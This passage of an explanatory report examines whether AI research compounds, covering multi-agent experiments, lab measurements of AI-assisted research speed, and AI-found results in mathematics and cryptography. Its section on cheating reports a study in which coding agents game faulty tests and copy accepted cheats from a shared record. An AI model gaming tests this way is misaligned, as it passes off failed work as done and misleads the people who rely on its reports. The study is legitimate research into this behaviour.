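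The fresh agents inherited a good program but not their predecessors' beliefs about what could not work. Such beliefs can narrow a search, as an inherited theory of the wheel apparently did for the students in Lille.

Tan and colleagues also cite less encouraging studies, in which teams often fail to beat one strong agent when time and money are short. Discussion can produce a compromise worse than the best member's answer, and agents in a debate may adopt a majority view that is wrong.

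Progress also levelled off in a much longer experiment. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents shared a permanent record of experiments for almost 12 days. The record held every result, failure and untested idea, with links to the earlier work each one built on. The agents had to set the weights of a new language model using existing models, without training the new one. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Random weights scored 3.39, and a trained model of similar size scores about 1.0.

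The agents got the score down to 1.90. The winning method was certainly a joint product. It had 144 earlier contributions in its ancestry, and 115 of the 144 links were between different accounts, nearly all of which belonged to agents. But the first 18 scored attempts, made in about 13 hours, produced 98 percent of the improvement, and the other 1,106 lowered the score by only 0.03. A long ancestry is therefore weak evidence that much knowledge has accumulated.

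After five days, more than a third of the contributions were variations on one idea. Zhang and colleagues then added a display of neglected ideas and told eight of the agents to look at it first. Within hours, agents were improving a part of the model that had been no use to them before, but the gains were small. Nobody tested agents working separately with the same computing power, so we don't know whether the shared record helped at all. Zhang and colleagues agree that this comparison is still needed.

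Another response to a stalled search is to change the search method. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own method during a task, including how it picks earlier programs to build on and how it diagnoses its own failures. It did better than rival systems on all ten tasks of an algorithm-design test, and its average score was 20.5 percent higher than that of EvoX, which can revise only parts of its method. The agent accumulates skill at searching as well as solutions. That skill could be more valuable in the long run, but only if a method the agent develops on one task also helps with the next.

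### Whether agents use what others leave behind

The agents in these team experiments knew that others were working on the same problem. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that didn't know this. Four agents each got a short arithmetic problem and a notepad that seemed private but was shared by all four. Two of the agents had halves of the same problem. In one trial, one had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the other the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

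| Model | Trials in which an agent read another's note | Trials in which both agents got the joint answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
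| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The more capable models did not always do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller than Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5 nano was the smallest OpenAI model in the study. Some of the reads happened by accident because two agents had given their notes the same name, which is one reason the second column is a better guide to real cooperation.

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down an intermediate result. Once another agent's note was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 trials. The instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's notes in only one trial of 50, because they looked once at the start, when the notepad was still empty. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and found much the same pattern.

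The problems were too short for anything to accumulate. But accumulation cannot start unless someone leaves work behind and someone looks for it, and one sentence was enough to change whether this happened. A small change in habits may similarly decide whether a group of agents begins to build on its own work.

### Customs and languages that outlast their makers

Some experimenters have not given the agents a fixed goal. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents must find food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 steps. They can leave written notes that outlast them and that other agents can read and change. Each run started with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans.

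In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to rules for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that also drew on maps of where to find food. In another sequence, an agent wrote a note ordering everyone to report to a "command hub". Manifestos for freedom appeared in response, and fewer than 200 steps after the first order, a new one threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

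The most informative comparison is with a version in which agents could write notes but not read any. There, agents helped each other less than in any other version, fought more, and wrote 3.3 notes each instead of 5.3. Reading notes therefore changed how the agents behaved. However, a growing stock of customs did not help the group survive. Populations that couldn't read notes lasted longer, for 2,251 steps on average compared with 1,671. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because they had less to keep track of.

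The agents' language model was also trained on a huge amount of human writing, presumably including many rules and manifestos, so it is hard to tell how far the agents developed these customs rather than recalling them. The family trees are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged which notes descended from which.

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that agents can learn something they could not have invented. Pairs of agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other knew the treatments, and every character they sent used up time. Stronger models developed a compressed language that people couldn't follow, but two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, never developed one.

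The experimenters then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. The newcomer could see earlier messages and what the agents had done in response, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on a language. Even models that couldn't create a language learned one this way. Newcomers also asked what particular words meant, but less often if they had seen more examples.

Like the chimpanzees in Zambia, the weaker models could learn something they had failed to invent. A few strong models could therefore invent things that many cheaper models then use. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution. Their results with newcomers show that models can pass on an invention, but for culture to accumulate, later learners would also have to improve what they learn.

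### Cheating that spreads

Agents can learn bad habits from each other by the same route. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test in each set was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions were not to tailor a program to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

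Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who saw them in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

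The agents kept a cheat here because the verifier scored it inaccurately, whereas the accurate score in the digit-reading task had let them keep real improvements.

Vaid found much less evidence that the habit of cheating lasts, as it must to accumulate, than that it spreads. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents where nobody gave warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents then cheated on the second problem.

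The habit might last longer if a developer trained new models on work the system had accepted. Vaid leaves that question open, but the POLIS models trained on unchecked solutions are a reason for concern.

### What nobody has tested yet

The longest of these runs lasted 12 days, and its agents made almost all their progress in the first 13 hours. The task may simply have had little left to find after that. A better test of the effect of duration would use a problem with many stages of increasing difficulty and give agents working separately the same computing power throughout.

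The clearest gains from teamwork came on tasks where agents could measure their progress as they went. POLIS managed without an answer key, but mostly in mathematics, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one. None of the experiments involved a problem like choosing an economic policy, where a good idea may look bad for years. Teams might still help with such problems if agents could invent useful intermediate tests, which Park and colleagues consider possible.

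Writing and arithmetic helped people with nearly everything they did afterwards, but a very small program for reading digits doesn't help with packing shapes. The closest result to a broader gain is the POLIS models' improvement of 5 to 17 points on the science test, though the smallest model would have done better with one of the solo methods. Researchers could directly test whether what a group learns in one field helps in another by giving a new group another group's notes from a different field, then comparing its progress with that of a group that started without them.

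## What AI laboratories and the wider market show

AI companies already use agents to help build their next models, so their records could show compounding on a far larger scale than any experiment. These records can help show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Whether one company can keep the gains is a separate question, because a company could double its pace without pulling ahead if its rivals did the same.

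### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents managing 79 percent when watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

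These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed. If researchers had learned to keep the hardest tasks for themselves, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

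Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

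A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark and the October finding could both be true if research is getting harder, as it did for computer chips, and AI's help is keeping progress on its old trend. But the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

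### Why the measures disagree

Suppose 100 tasks would take a researcher three hours each, or 300 hours in all. Explaining each task to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes the failures by hand. An agent that succeeds 23 percent of the time cuts the total to 281 hours, and one that succeeds 46 percent of the time cuts it to 212. Doubling the success rate raises the speed-up on these tasks from 7 percent to 42 percent.

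AI's share of the code is an even less direct measure of the pace of progress. A project might take 20 hours of coding, ten hours of deciding what to try and ten hours of waiting for experiments. If agents write 100 percent of the code in two hours, the project takes 22 hours instead of 40, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed.

In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected the work that agents do worst to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced. Over the previous six months, a human had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers were running a record number of experiments each, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power,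 so agents can't explain all of the increase.

The amount of AI that researchers use is an even weaker measure. OpenAI found that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. But that figure rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, or when an agent runs all night without making progress.

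Interviews with OpenAI's researchers give the most direct sign of one model contributing to the next. The researchers said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least the ones the interviewers asked about. They said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement.

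### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, the AI testing organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

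METR's main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts the improvement of Anthropic's models at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

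Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). One reason for the difference is that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power. The polls are also poor evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

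To show compounding, Anthropic would have to speed up repeatedly as its models improved, so even a real doubling would not be enough. A single new method can produce a gain of that size. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without this training gained six points a year. The new method therefore more than doubled the pace, which then stayed steady. METR thinks a lasting change at Anthropic is more plausible than a single jump because newer, unreleased models also fit the faster trend. But a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the change look bigger than it was. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration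 over the next year.

It also matters how much of the models' improvement comes from better research. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of that figure have usually been too high. If better algorithms produce most of the gains, AI systems that find them could greatly speed up progress. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so cheap AI researchers might still lack enough chips for their experiments.

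### What company figures leave out

Each company chose what to measure and publish, and its interests could bias the results either way. A company that sells coding agents benefits from evidence that they work, but one facing calls for a slowdown may prefer a low estimate of how fast it is progressing.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe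 was low.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on the redacted evidence.

The records are also short. OpenAI's headline comparison covers seven months, and Anthropic's faster period had lasted about a year when METR assessed it. In records this short, a one-time increase in speed could look much like the start of a long acceleration.

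### Mathematics, with a computer to check the proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

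The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version appeared. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions, and the result for a wider family of functions, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

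This achievement relied on much human work. Claude had learned from mathematicians' writing, and people had spent years building Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so everyone could agree on what the computer had to check.

Others can reuse the result immediately, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems that hold if the hypothesis is true. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* would then be wrong by less than

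√*x* × ln *x*/(8π)

for any *x* above about 2,700. Among numbers of up to 40 digits, there are about 10³⁸ primes, and the error is below 4 × 10²⁰. The new proof removed the "if", and nobody had to redo Schoenfeld's work.

The ideas inside the proof are harder to reuse. Someone who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to finish the first version and 13 days to finish the second. The shorter proof is a good example of the ratchet, because people could concentrate on making the proof manageable once the first version had established the result. But checking a proof by computer doesn't show which steps would help with another problem, so someone still has to work that out.

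Mathematical results are less reliable when a computer hasn't fully checked them. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Quick checking becomes more valuable as more people and agents build on a result.

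In many other fields, a check takes much longer. If each improvement to a medical treatment needs a two-year trial before anyone can build on it, a decade has room for only five improvements in a row. With hour-long checks, it would have room for more than 87,000. Running more trials at once would test more ideas, but the number of successive improvements would still be limited to five. AI research falls between these cases, since agents can test a small piece of code in seconds, but a full-scale training run can take months. There is also no quick test of whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

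### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's early lead in reasoning models shows how quickly rivals can catch up. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, three months after the company introduced this kind of model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 by the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 16 days later. These differences are close to the margin of error, but Google had clearly caught up within about six months of OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a reasoning model, R1, with open weights and a paper explaining how it worked.

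The leading companies are still close together. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games. But even one of the world's richest companies can be far behind the leaders. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 44 on the general index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

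The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. They are some months behind the best released models and further behind those that leading laboratories haven't released. But a developer can't take back weights once they are public, so any advance that reaches an open model stops being exclusive.

More computing power can offset a rival's lead in algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory whose algorithms are six months behind could match the leader with about 2.4 times the computing power.

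The lead could grow if the leader speeds up and its rival does not. If the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its pace, after a year it will be ahead by 18 months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace at once, the lead will still be six months of progress at the old pace.

A laboratory can use its newest model for research before anyone else can buy it. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink points to this early access and to the large sums laboratories can spend on running agents. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 worth of AI a day for 250 working days a year, the annual cost would be $600 million at list prices. Other large AI companies could afford that, but most universities couldn't. Rivals can buy a model once it is released, though, which limits how long early access helps.

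### Leaks, secrets and chips

Ideas spread through published papers and people who change employers, much as experts carried cannon-making to Iran. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speed-up, and new staff can bring methods from elsewhere. Distillation lets a rival learn from a product without knowing how its maker built it. A successful product also shows other companies that an approach is worth trying.

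Companies therefore publish some things and hide others. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released graphs of how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. The graphs let outsiders judge how fast models are improving without revealing how to build one. Anthropic redacted more useful details, including estimates of algorithmic progress, and told METR that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is evidence that Anthropic thinks it knows something its rivals don't, though it might overestimate the value of its secrets.

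Chips are much harder to copy than ideas, and their owners can easily switch them to other work. In August OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra for security reasons, and the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to work on other models. A company with many chips can therefore still benefit from them when its research changes direction or when it copies a rival's idea.

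Revenue can pay for more chips, which can bring in more revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. This feedback loop hasn't simply favoured whoever was ahead. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would draw level in about a year if it started with a third of OpenAI's revenue.

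### Secrets in cryptography

A discovery in cryptography can give its owner power over others for as long as it stays secret. If only one person knows of a serious weakness in a system, they might read private messages or forge signatures until others replace the system.

In October Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal model had taken under half an hour to solve the old puzzle of where the "seed" numbers in widely used American cryptographic standards came from. The US National Security Agency had supplied the numbers without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden backdoor. Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Anyone can check the result by running the generator, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the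 answer, reproduced it.

In early November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had within weeks found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older encryption method. One allows attackers to get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld some of their findings. They told the US government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement* of 5 December (2026) announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

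At least three companies can therefore make discoveries of this kind. More than one company has also made discoveries in mathematics. OpenAI's *Milestone* page records that one of its models disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture in May, six months before Anthropic's proof. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows whether the hidden cryptography findings overlap, but a company that hides a weakness can't stop others from finding it independently.

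The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). How long a secret lasts depends on how many others are looking for it. If one rival has a 10 percent chance each month of finding the same weakness, the secret has a 53 percent chance of lasting six months. With three such rivals working independently, the chance is 15 percent.
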